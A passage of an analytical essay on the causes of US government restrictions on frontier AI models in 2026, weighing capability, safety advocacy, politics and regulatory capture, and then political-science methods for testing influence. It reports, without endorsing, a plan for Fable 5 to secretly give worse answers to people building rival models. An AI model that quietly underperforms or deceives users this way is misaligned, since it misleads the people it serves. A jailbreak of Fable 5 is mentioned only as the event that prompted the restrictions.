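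A lead of a few months weakens the case for the restrictions, because anyone can download GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and run it without its maker's safeguards. But the short lead is little evidence of what moved officials, who may have wanted those months badly. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that on 22 June the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI would dramatically speed up cyber threats within months.

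Z.ai provided some of the better evidence for the capability explanation. In August it announced that it would delay publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). American donors and campaign groups are unlikely to have led a Chinese company to hold back its own product. But Z.ai may have been copying Anthropic, either out of caution or because Anthropic's announcement had been such good publicity.

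### The Covid-19 parable

Mowshowitz defends the people who gave the warnings by comparing them to those who warned about Covid in January 2020 and urged governments to prepare, for example with travel bans and screening. Others opposed such talk. In his account, the virus was obviously going to spread by February, but the government did nothing, and in March America locked down under improvised rules. He says that by his critics' logic, the people who had warned about the virus were to blame for the lockdowns and should have been pleased with them. He compares this to blaming him for having once warned of termites when someone later found some and burned down his house.

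The analogy holds in two respects. The virus would have spread whether or not anyone mentioned it, and models would probably have become good at hacking without campaign groups, since companies in two countries were competing to build better ones. In both cases, people also got different measures from those they asked for. They asked for early screening and got a lockdown, and they asked for a statute with defined tests and got a letter that shut down a model on a Friday evening.

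Unlike the people who warned about Covid-19, Anthropic had made the thing it warned about. It also controlled when the public learned of the model, and was for a time the main source of information on what it could do. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, accounts for this difference in a parable in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. He imagines a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. A company that has lobbied for stricter rules announces that a slight overdose of its new cancer drug is lethal, and limits the drug to approved patients. The government sets up a voluntary safety review, but the company skips it and releases the drug more widely. A few patients end up in hospital. Officials who have heard a lot about the company's devotion to safety feel misled and ban the drug indefinitely.

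In Ball's version, the company's own warnings affect the outcome, as Anthropic's may have in June. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, when officials telephoned Amodei, he tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they complained that he had not taken the jailbreak seriously enough. Ball concedes that his parable is unfair to Anthropic on one point. The company could not have skipped the government's voluntary review, because the review did not yet exist when it released Fable 5.

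The evidence of harm was also clearer in March 2020, when people were dying of the virus and officials could see this without help from those who had warned of it. The June directive followed a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, and officials had to decide what that meant. Marcus (2026) argued in *The White House’s shambolic AI policy* that they had panicked over something ordinary, since essentially every language model can be jailbroken. Because the facts were so ambiguous, warnings could influence officials more than they could in March 2020.

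Marcus also held Anthropic responsible "to a considerable degree", partly for overselling doom and partly because it had repeatedly called for export controls. This suggests another weakness in the Covid-19 analogy. Quarantine is centuries old, so governments did not need the people warning about Covid-19 to suggest it. Officials facing a dangerous AI model had few precedents and may have turned to measures that the AI debate had made familiar. But Anthropic had campaigned for limits on selling advanced chips to China, and the government made the decision to go further and bar the company's own foreign employees from its model.

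Even with the virus, warnings affected what governments did. The governments that locked down in March 2020 relied on epidemiologists' projections of deaths. The parable is therefore a good answer to people who blame risk advocates but a poor one to people who say only that the advocates had influence.

There is some evidence that catastrophic language had reached the top of the administration. In the spring, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Wall Street Journal that the "ultimate threat" from AI was that somebody could stumble into something "10 times worse than Covid" using biological data, Transformer reported. Bessent was one of the officials who wanted the executive order signed. Risk advocates had been discussing pandemics for years, and no hacking test would have suggested that example to him. But after 2020 he would hardly have needed an advocate to think of it.

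### The rules that were not ready

The argument about preparation is that officials, once alarmed, had no procedure to follow, and that those who had fought every proposed procedure share responsibility for the system that resulted. This argument does not depend on who alarmed the officials. Fortune (2026) cites complaints that the new system had no published criteria and no way to appeal. One critic, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" built out of laws meant for other purposes.

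Shakeel Hashim of Transformer blamed the lack of clear rules on opponents of regulation such as Andreessen, and called it foolish to blame safety activists who had asked for defined rules for years. Marcus (2026) endorsed this view in a post on X on 26 June and also blamed Sacks, saying that the two men had steered the government wrong and left it "utterly unprepared". Two weeks earlier he had blamed Anthropic's talk of doom for the directive. The two positions are compatible, because a company can help cause a panic while other people are responsible for the government's lack of preparation for it.

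The best evidence for the argument is that Trump ended compulsory reporting in January 2025. Just Security points out that the reporting was meant to reveal the kind of risk his officials were now reacting to. If it had continued, officials would have had more than two years' experience of reading developers' test results by June 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, testified that the new capabilities followed a trend nearly two years old and "should not have come as a surprise".

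In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the law professors Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein made this argument as a prediction, before the directive existed. They wrote on 26 May, five days after Trump had called off the signing of his executive order. They examined a leaked draft and found it very mild. Most of it would have had the government strengthen its own computer systems, hire more security staff and coordinate the repair of software flaws. Even so, Sacks telephoned the president on the morning of the planned signing, reportedly to pass on the fear that a voluntary review would become licensing.

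They argued that the government would keep intervening in AI through back channels even if the order were scrapped, and that a White House under pressure would improvise when a serious threat came. They saw a choice between considered rules now and rules that would be "indiscriminate and panicked later".

Just over two weeks later, and ten days after Trump signed a version of the order, the Commerce Department sent its directive to Anthropic. This panic fits the prediction only in part, because the prediction was about what would happen without an orderly process, and the president had already approved one. Supporters of the argument can say that the process did not yet exist in practice, since agencies still had weeks to design it. Sceptics can reply that a voluntary framework would not have stopped officials who were willing to use export-control law.

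The sceptics' reply points to two kinds of preparation that the argument often blurs: giving officials knowledge and staff, and passing a law that limits what they may do. Ball emphasises the second. When the US Food and Drug Administration refuses a drug, it must give its reasons in writing and rely only on grounds that Congress has allowed, and the company can appeal, eventually to a court. Biden's order gave AI developers no comparable protection, and Trump was able to cancel it with a signature. Mowshowitz, who lists that order and California's vetoed SB 1047 as lost opportunities, admits that any president can issue more orders. The abandoned rules would therefore have left officials better informed but would not have limited their power.

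The government had somewhat more expertise than Marcus's "utterly unprepared" implies, since CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations by May. Ball's explanation is that senior officials judged the severity of the jailbreak themselves, in a hurry and without much technical background. If he is right, more testers might not have helped unless officials had been required to consult them.

Opponents of regulation also had reasons that later events have not refuted. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that the draft's 90-day window before release, which the signed order cut to 30 days, was a real burden in a fast-moving race. Officials who helped choose a model's early users could favor some companies over others. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models within three months, perhaps more than CAISI could handle. Ball, who does not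 oppose oversight, judged that the signed order had created a licensing regime in practice, as Sacks had feared.

Sacks and Andreessen share responsibility for the missing rules with others. Hashim himself faulted state and federal legislators for moving too slowly. The risk advocates may also have contributed unintentionally. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a source who said the signing was cancelled because Trump hates regulation and the order was "just something doomers wanted". If that is accurate, a modest proposal about network security was set back because the president associated it with people who predict catastrophe.

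### Why a real danger does not settle who shaped the response

The same danger can produce very different policies. Britain had better public evidence about Mythos than anyone, because its own institute had run the tests. Britain published the results, and its National Cyber Security Centre encouraged organisations to improve their basic defences and to use AI for defence. The United States used export controls. The difference is partly one of power, since Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies and Britain could not have ordered them to withdraw a model worldwide. But the United States could also have published its tests, told companies to repair their systems, and left the models on sale.

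Even within the United States, officials treated similar models differently. GPT-5.5 performed nearly as well as Mythos Preview on the British tests, and OpenAI made it broadly available in the spring. According to Hyperdimensional, Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, praised the company for this and said that GPT-5.5 might be the first such model "that defenders actually get to use". At about that time, the White House was objecting to Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to some 70 more organisations. In its review of the evidence, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discusses sceptics who noted that the launch of GPT-5.5 had led to no cyber catastrophe.

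If hacking ability alone had determined policy, GPT-5.5 should also have met some resistance. The government may have judged its safeguards better, or the later version of Mythos may have been much more capable. Officials may also not have grasped what GPT-5.5 could do, because OpenAI had not announced it as a threat. That would support the view that Anthropic's warning led to the restrictions indirectly. Ball suggests that political bias may have played a part. He writes that the officials who assessed the Fable 5 jailbreak brought to the task "a set of political prejudices about the company" that had made the model.

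## The case that partisan politics and company interests produced them

Ball suspects that political prejudice affected how officials handled Fable 5. If it did, the officials need not have believed any warning about catastrophe. They may have restricted models because of a quarrel with one company, a change of advisers, pressure from the populist right or rivalry with China. Other sceptics attribute the oversight to business interests, arguing that AI companies talked up the danger because they stood to gain from regulation.

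### The quarrel with Anthropic

Trump's circle disliked Anthropic before Mythos existed. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks called the company "woke" and later, in October 2025, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The two sides broke openly in February 2026 over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American business. The designation kept Anthropic's models out of the armed forces and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

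The government made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in a separate court for each. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended both the Pentagon's designation and Trump's wider ban, as Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and concluded that the government had been punishing a critic. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it, which did not fit a "genuine fear" of sabotage.

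A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two to one. The majority held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public criticism and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), considers this inconsistent with Lin's findings. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably grant it.

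Neither court ruled on the June directive, which came from a different department under a different law. Lin's ruling is still relevant, because an administration that had used one national-security power to punish Anthropic might have used another for the same purpose. Herrera and Nolan say the contract dispute set the stage for the directive. A White House official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) called the dispute completely unrelated. Ball, quoted in Nguyen's *Vibe-decoding the White House-Anthropic fight over Fable* (2026), called Anthropic "a political enemy of this Administration", partly by the company's own choice. Nguyen collected several conflicting accounts of that weekend, including one in which officials simply could not stand the company's manner. Most came from unnamed people, and she warns that factions around Trump have long used leaks against each other.

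A simple grudge against Anthropic does not easily explain what officials did between March and June. By mid-April they were discussing how the government might use Mythos itself, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then met Amodei, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) interpreted as a sign that relations were improving. At the end of the month, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) described draft guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. The administration also approved a list of 111 more organisations to receive Mythos, according to a Washington Post account summarised by Herrera and Nolan. In the Post's account, trust broke down again when Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more names, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials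 suspected of ties to China.

### How the government treated OpenAI

Hostility to Anthropic cannot explain why officials also restricted GPT-5.6, a model from its main competitor, OpenAI. OpenAI was on much better terms with the president. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Altman sat beside Trump while Amodei sat across the table. A source told Axios that such restrictions were now what happened "with models of that caliber".

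Partisan politics and company interests might explain why officials were gentler with OpenAI than with Anthropic. After a 90-minute deadline, Anthropic received an order, backed by criminal and civil penalties, for a model its customers were already using. OpenAI received a request before its launch, and then sent officials the names of proposed customers for comment, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks, while the public waited about two weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In May, officials had also examined the expansion of Anthropic's partner programme more closely than that of OpenAI's "trusted access" programme for GPT-5.5, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

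The difference has other explanations. OpenAI was already cooperating with officials, and by the time of the request it had seen what could happen to a company that argued. Its model was not yet on sale, so a request was enough, whereas Fable 5 had to come off the market. Officials also complained that Anthropic at first refused to do anything about the jailbreak, though a source close to the company denied this to Axios. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much a grudge contributed.

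The OpenAI case is also weaker evidence of even-handedness than it looks. When officials made their request to OpenAI, they had already acted against Anthropic, and the government was defending itself in court against a charge of retaliation. Letting OpenAI release a comparable model freely two weeks after the directive would have made that charge more believable. Officials may have made the request because they sincerely applied one standard to both companies or because they needed to appear to.

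### New advisers, old supporters and China

The policy may have changed because Sacks, the most determined opponent of the change, had left. He left his White House post in late March, about two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. Treasury Secretary Bessent then led much of the response because he worried about attacks on the financial system. Amazon took its warning about Fable 5 to him even though he does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Wiles had seldom been involved in AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's concerns.

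The dates fit this explanation and the argument from capability equally well, because Sacks left his post as adviser at almost the same time as the model arrived. Sacks also kept most of his influence. In May he attended briefings on the executive order, and his call to the president helped stop the signing. He then supported the June directive, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. If his absence had made restrictions possible, he should have been either powerless or opposed to them.

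His former colleagues also disagreed with one another. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Wiles publicly rebuked him, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the testing. These disputes help explain why the policy changed so often and why the Treasury had such a large part in it, but Bessent first took up the subject because of Mythos.

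Trump also faced pressure from his own supporters. A few days before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies sent him an open letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before their release. Humans First, a conservative group whose slogan is that technology should serve humans and "not replace them", organised the letter. Frazier and Rozenshtein read it as a call for mandatory testing that reflected the movement's deep suspicion of Silicon Valley. Kahn attributes such suspicion more generally to fear for jobs and children's mental health, opposition to nearby data centres, and a belief among many religious Christians that AI is a kind of false god.

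Trump could therefore have had an electoral reason to restrict AI companies without caring about hacking or extinction. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought his falling poll numbers might tempt him to do so. But Bannon's side lost at first. Within days of the letter, Trump called off even a voluntary scheme after Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telephoned him. The letter had asked for mandatory approval, but the order Trump signed in June disclaimed any power to require it. The June directive was compulsory, but it followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak and applied to one company's models. The letter is evidence that the right pressed Trump for restrictions, but not that this pressure influenced him.

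Trump cited rivalry with China as his reason for calling off the signing in May, but three weeks later the same rivalry was an argument for restriction. The controls followed suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). According to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because of the South Korean company. News reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

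The rivalry was much the same in May and June, so it cannot by itself explain why Trump drew back from a mild scheme and his administration then imposed a severe one. It is better at explaining the form of the directive. Sorting users by nationality makes sense if the fear is that a foreign power will obtain a weapon, but very little sense if the fear is loss of control, because a model that has escaped its makers is just as dangerous if all its customers are American. The political explanation therefore accounts for the directive's form better than the claim that advocates designed the policy.

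### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when firms use the rules that govern them for their own ends, such as keeping out rivals. Sacks repeated his accusation of it in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks said that a federal AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans get driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the agency would be a handicap against China, which would not accept the same constraints. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange.

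Some costs of obeying a rule, such as a security team or a set of tests, are about the same for large and small companies. To use invented numbers, suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on compliance, and developers normally keep 15% of their revenue as profit.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the law | $3 billion | $7.5 million |
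| Compliance cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 20% |
| Result after the law | $2.99 billion profit | $2.5 million loss |

Relative to revenue, the law costs the small developer 400 times as much as the large one and turns the small developer's profit into a loss. If the small developer closes, the large one may gain some of its customers.

Yet the large developer may still lose money. Suppose it gains half of the small firm's sales, or $25 million. At the same profit rate, it earns $3.75 million from them, well short of the $10 million the law costs. At least three such rivals would have to close for it to recover that cost. Capture is therefore attractive when a rule removes a lot of competition. But OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's most important American rivals, could easily meet such a cost, and Chinese developers might be beyond the law's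 reach.

An exemption changes the result again, because a law that applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million imposes a cost on large firms that their smaller competitors avoid. Amodei relies on this point in his defence. He wrote that whether regulation favours big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt firms with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models.

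That answers only the simplest version of the charge. A firm just under the threshold has a reason to stay there, and waiting for approval can hurt a start-up with one product more than a company that can keep selling its older models. Kahn accepts that large firms find it easier to comply, but he doubts this settles the matter. He notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and he thinks the public is better off with food safety rules.

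The restrictions of 2026 do not look much like successful regulatory capture, because they fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that capture should have protected. Herrera and Nolan called the export controls an existential threat to Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public. Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. Anthropic may have hoped for a law that would help its business, but if so, its plan failed and does not explain why the government acted as it did.

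### What companies gain from talking about danger

Warnings about AI can benefit a company even if no regulation follows. In September 2026, as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for independent testing of their models, the Associated Press asked what they stood to gain. Its report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, cited the coming midterm elections and the companies' plans to sell shares. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the biggest companies were building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and suppliers. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, such as the military use of AI.

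Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is expensive, though it might reassure investors. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, noted that the companies wanted to choose their own evaluators and were not asking for more oversight by his old agency. His current employer evaluates AI models, so the plan he was criticising might bring it business.

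The report also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because of his fears about AI and now leads an advocacy group. He said the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's will to act. Sacks thinks almost the opposite, that Anthropic warns of danger in order to get strict rules. If Kokotajlo is right that the warnings help companies avoid such rules, the companies' interests made federal restrictions less likely.

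Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, explains in more detail how safety benefits Anthropic. When it launched Fable 5, the company began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including data from businesses it had promised to keep none from. Anthropic said this would help it detect jailbreaks and that it would not train on the data. Thompson suspects it eventually will, because records of real use are among the best material for improving a model. Anthropic also announced that Fable 5 would perform worse for people using it to develop competing frontier models, without notifying them, to avoid speeding up less careful developers. It soon began openly passing such requests to an older model instead.

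Thompson thinks Anthropic's people really believe that they alone take the danger seriously enough, and that this belief attracts researchers and excuses decisions that happen to be good for business. He respects this combination and also fears it, because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify a great deal. His evidence, however, is about rules that Anthropic made for its own products. Those rules brought it commercial advantages without any help from Washington, so they show that safety can be profitable, but they are little evidence of who caused the federal restrictions.

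Many companies had interests on the other side. Musk and Zuckerberg, who both spoke to Trump before he called off the signing of the draft order, run companies that develop advanced models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Trump in September that there had been too much alarm about AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they favoured the voluntary testing in the draft order. The industry was so divided that almost any decision would have pleased some powerful company, so identifying one that benefited does little to show that company interests produced the decision.

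Showing that company interests produced a policy requires evidence that a company gained from it, sought it for that reason, and changed what officials did. OpenAI presumably gained when its rival's best models went offline in June, but that is not evidence that it wanted the directive or had any part in it. Amazon did have a part, because its chief executive told the government about the jailbreak, but its investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic had given it a reason to keep quiet.

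### Where these explanations meet the advocates

Anthropic warns about the risks of AI and also has a commercial interest in how it is regulated. When Amodei asks Congress to let the government block unsafe models, he could be acting from sincere fear, a commercial plan, or both. Cases in which safety cost the company money help to distinguish these motives. Refusing the Pentagon's terms lost it government business, and withholding Mythos from general sale presumably lost it customers. Thompson's account suggests that even these decisions could be commercial, since a reputation for principle attracts researchers and may be worth more than the lost sales. But if every costly act is treated as a clever investment, no evidence could show that the company was sincere.

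The populist right may have taken its demand for testing models before release from the risk advocates. Such testing does nothing for people who have lost jobs to AI or who don't want a data centre next door, so it is an odd remedy for the movement's grievances, but many risk advocates had been requesting it for years. They were also seeking support on the right. The day after Trump called off the signing, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which Republican voters favoured such testing. However, a draft order about testing was already under discussion that month, and Bannon's allies may simply have asked for a stronger version.

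Even the quarrel with Anthropic was partly due to advocacy. Sacks attacked the company in October 2025, months before the contract dispute, over its campaign for state and federal regulation. If that resentment made officials harsher in June, warnings about AI contributed to the directive by angering people in government rather than persuading them. Some of the administration's allies have since used the warnings themselves. In November 2026 a Trump-aligned think tank urged the appeals court in Washington to let its ruling for the Pentagon stand, and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

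## How influence on a policy is tested

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its own preferences. When the Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's warnings against Anthropic, the warnings had an effect, but political scientists would not call it influence. Likewise, if Anthropic's warnings helped to bring about the June directive, which the company opposed, they were a cause of the directive but not an influence on it in this sense. People who say that risk advocates got what they wanted are claiming influence and have to show that the result matched what the advocates asked for, while people who say that the warnings backfired have to show only causation.

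Dür lists four channels of influence. Groups lobby officials directly, campaign to change public opinion, and help to choose who holds office. Companies can also have influence without asking for anything, because officials worry about where those companies will invest. Influence can occur while the agenda is forming, when officials make a decision, or when they carry it out. A researcher who studied only the week Trump signed the June order would miss any influence advocates had in 2023.

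### Imagining the policy without its supposed cause

In the counterfactual test, researchers consider what would have happened without the supposed cause. If officials would have taken the same steps at about the same time without any advocacy, then advocacy did not cause them.

Nobody can rerun 2026 without risk advocates, so judging whether their warnings led to oversight requires a theory of how officials behave. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, says all counterfactuals depend on theory in this way, and recommends them mainly as a way for people to discover theories they already hold. For example, someone who is sure that the government would have restricted Mythos anyway probably believes that states always try to control powerful weapons. A researcher can check that belief against other technologies.

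The answer also depends on how much one imagines removing. Removing only the campaign groups would probably leave the companies and their models in place, but removing everyone who ever feared an AI catastrophe might also remove Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists OpenAI among the organisations that AI researchers and campaigners set up to understand and shape the technology's effects on society. Without these companies, there might have been no Mythos to restrict in April 2026. The fairer test of advocacy removes only the organised persuasion and keeps the companies and their models.

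Comparing real cases can replace some of the imagining. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert networks, recommends comparing countries with and without an active network, and comparing one government's policies before, during and after the network's activity. Comparing countries is difficult here because Britain, which responded to Mythos differently from the United States, has risk advocates too. Belfield himself worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. Comparing the American government with itself over time is more promising, because the warnings were much louder in some months than in others.

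### Tracing the decision

Process tracing means following a decision step by step to see whether the supposed cause led to it. The researcher finds out what a group wanted, whom it reached, how those people reacted and what ended up in the final text. Dür's example is a 1995 study by Maria Green Cowles, who argued that a club of industrialists, the European Round Table, helped bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. Her evidence was that the club had access to leaders, its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and the dates matched.

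Van Evera grades the strength of such evidence by two properties. A prediction is certain if it must come true whenever the claim is right, and unique if no other known explanation would lead us to expect it. Combining the two properties gives four tests, illustrated here with the claim that a campaign group shaped the June order.

| Test | Certain? | Unique? | If the claim passes | If it fails | Illustration |
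|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Yes | No | Slight support | Claim fails | The group's ideas reached someone involved before the text was final |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | Strong support | Slight damage | A drafter's email pastes in the group's wording and credits the group |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Strong support | Claim fails | A full record shows who proposed each clause and why officials accepted it |
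| Straw in the wind | No | No | Slight support | Slight damage | A drafter once spoke at the group's conference |

Van Evera illustrates the tests with criminal cases. To be guilty, a murder suspect must have been in the state on the day of the murder, but many innocent people were there too. If witnesses saw him holding a smoking gun moments after the shot, he is almost certainly guilty, though many murderers are never seen with the gun. Van Evera admits that most of the predictions researchers work with are straws in the wind, which give only weak evidence either way. Several pieces of weak evidence can still make a good case together if they point the same way and come from independent sources.

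The most common mistake is to treat sequence as proof of cause. Coming before the effect is only a hoop test, which a cause must pass but other events can pass too. Anthropic announced Mythos before the June order, but the Pentagon's quarrel with the company, Sacks's departure from his post and the release of GPT-5.5 also came before it.

Van Evera also advises testing every link of a causal chain. The indirect path from Anthropic's fears to the restrictions has three links: fear led the company to withhold Mythos, the withholding alarmed officials, and the alarm produced the restrictions. He counts six testable claims in a chain of that length, because a researcher can also test whether steps that aren't next to each other are connected. Each uncertain link lowers confidence in the whole chain. For example, if a researcher were 80% sure of each link, given the ones before it, they should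 be only about 51% sure of the whole chain.

Missing records are harder to interpret. Some historians blame the Spanish-American War of 1898 on a conspiracy of American leaders who wanted the Philippines. Others object that no such plan appears in those leaders' diaries, letters or official files. The first group replies that good conspirators leave no records. Van Evera says the two sides disagree about how likely a conspiracy is to leave a trace. A briefing by TASO, a British organisation that evaluates higher-education programmes, repeats an example from the methodologists Bennett and Checkel, in which feeling no change in your pocket is good evidence that there is none. Finding no newspaper report of a private White House meeting is much weaker evidence that the meeting never happened. Grants, jobs and draft texts should eventually leave traces, but these may sit in closed files for years.

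This gives people who believe in organised influence some room to reply when a search finds nothing, but they cannot keep changing the claim. If they say that donors placed people in the deciding offices and no such people turn up, saying instead that donors changed the mood in Washington is a new claim. TASO's briefing says that the bigger such a change is, the more important it is to find and test new predictions.

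According to Dür, process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because researchers may assume that a step didn't happen when they find no record of it. He also warns against judging a group's influence by how active it is. The European Commission probably considers how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any agricultural reform, so farmers can have influence without lobbying much. Other groups lobby loudly to attract members or satisfy the ones they have.

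### Comparing the outcome with what a group asked for

Preference attainment measures how closely a policy matches a group's wishes. In one version that Dür describes, Schneider and Baltz took the distance between a group's ideal policy and a ministry's starting position, then subtracted the distance between that ideal and the final position.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0 stands for no government role in AI releases and 10 for licensing, and that the government moves from 1 to 4. A campaign group that wanted 8 scores 3, because its distance from the government's position shrank from 7 to 4. A company that wanted 0 scores −3, because its distance grew from 1 to 4. The group appears to have won and the company to have lost.

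Both scores could mislead. Test results on hacking might have moved the government to 4 without the group's help. The company might have been very influential if it stopped the government from going to 7. Something like this may have happened with the June order, whose review period shrank between the leaked draft and the version that Trump signed after hearing from opponents. The method can detect influence that nobody saw, since a secret conversation still affects the outcome. But it also counts lucky coincidences as influence, so Dür thinks it tends to overestimate influence and suggests combining it with process tracing.

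Risk advocates are hard to score as a group because some asked for government testing and others for a pause. A group with extreme demands can also move a policy a long way and still end up far from it. Dür suspects that this distorted a study of the 1992 climate convention that ranked participants by how close the result came to their positions and rated the United States much less influential than the European Union or Japan. Counting the demands a group wins is also tricky, because a group that wins one in five may have won the only one it cared about. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall later compared several such measures in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* and showed that the choice of measure affects the findings.

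### Asking insiders whom they credit

Researchers can also ask lobbyists, officials and outside experts who had influence. This takes few resources, and the people who answer can consider every channel of influence at once. But their answers reflect reputations, which may be wrong. Dür cites research on European trade policy in which campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the campaign groups.

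People also have reasons to distort their answers. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents do not organise against it. Opponents may exaggerate the group's influence to provoke a backlash, and officials prefer to say that nobody influenced them.

In the dispute over AI, both sides have a reason to overstate the advocates' power. Advocacy groups need to show donors that their money achieves something, and opponents of regulation gain if the public believes that a billion-dollar network wrote the rules. When both sides say the advocates are powerful, this is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between opposing sides usually is. Advocates also have a reason to deny responsibility for an order that proves unpopular.

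Much of what is known about the decisions of 2026 comes from anonymous sources. Readers cannot tell whether such a source was present for the decisions, or whether the source belongs to a faction that benefits from the story. One official may also be the source for similar reports in three newspapers, so those reports are not necessarily independent evidence. More weight should go to named officials describing their own part, documents from the time, and statements that harm the interests of the person making them.

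### How ideas wait for an opening

The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), proposed a theory that allows for the influence of both advocates and events. He described three largely independent streams in government: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have been refining (often for years), and politics, meaning elections, appointments and the public mood. A crisis or a change of personnel can briefly open a window in which people who have been pushing a proposal can attach it to the problem of the moment.

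On this theory, Mythos would be the problem, pre-release testing one of the waiting proposals, and Bessent's new role part of the politics. Advocates would only have had to keep a proposal in circulation until officials needed one, without convincing anyone that AI might end humanity. The theory's weakness is that almost any decision can look afterwards like the result of an open window. Crediting advocates would require evidence that officials took the idea from them rather than from drug regulation, export control or the testing that the government was already doing.

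Haas uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes and effects, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. In his theory, officials turn to such people when a crisis or a failed policy leaves them unsure of their own judgement. A standard example is the group of American arms-control specialists whose ideas helped shape the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

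Belfield applied this theory to people who work on AI. He took five conditions for success from Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, who had condensed the findings of earlier scholars:

1. The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand what other participants want.
3. The field has respected numerical data, deals with technical systems, and suits the norms of existing institutions.
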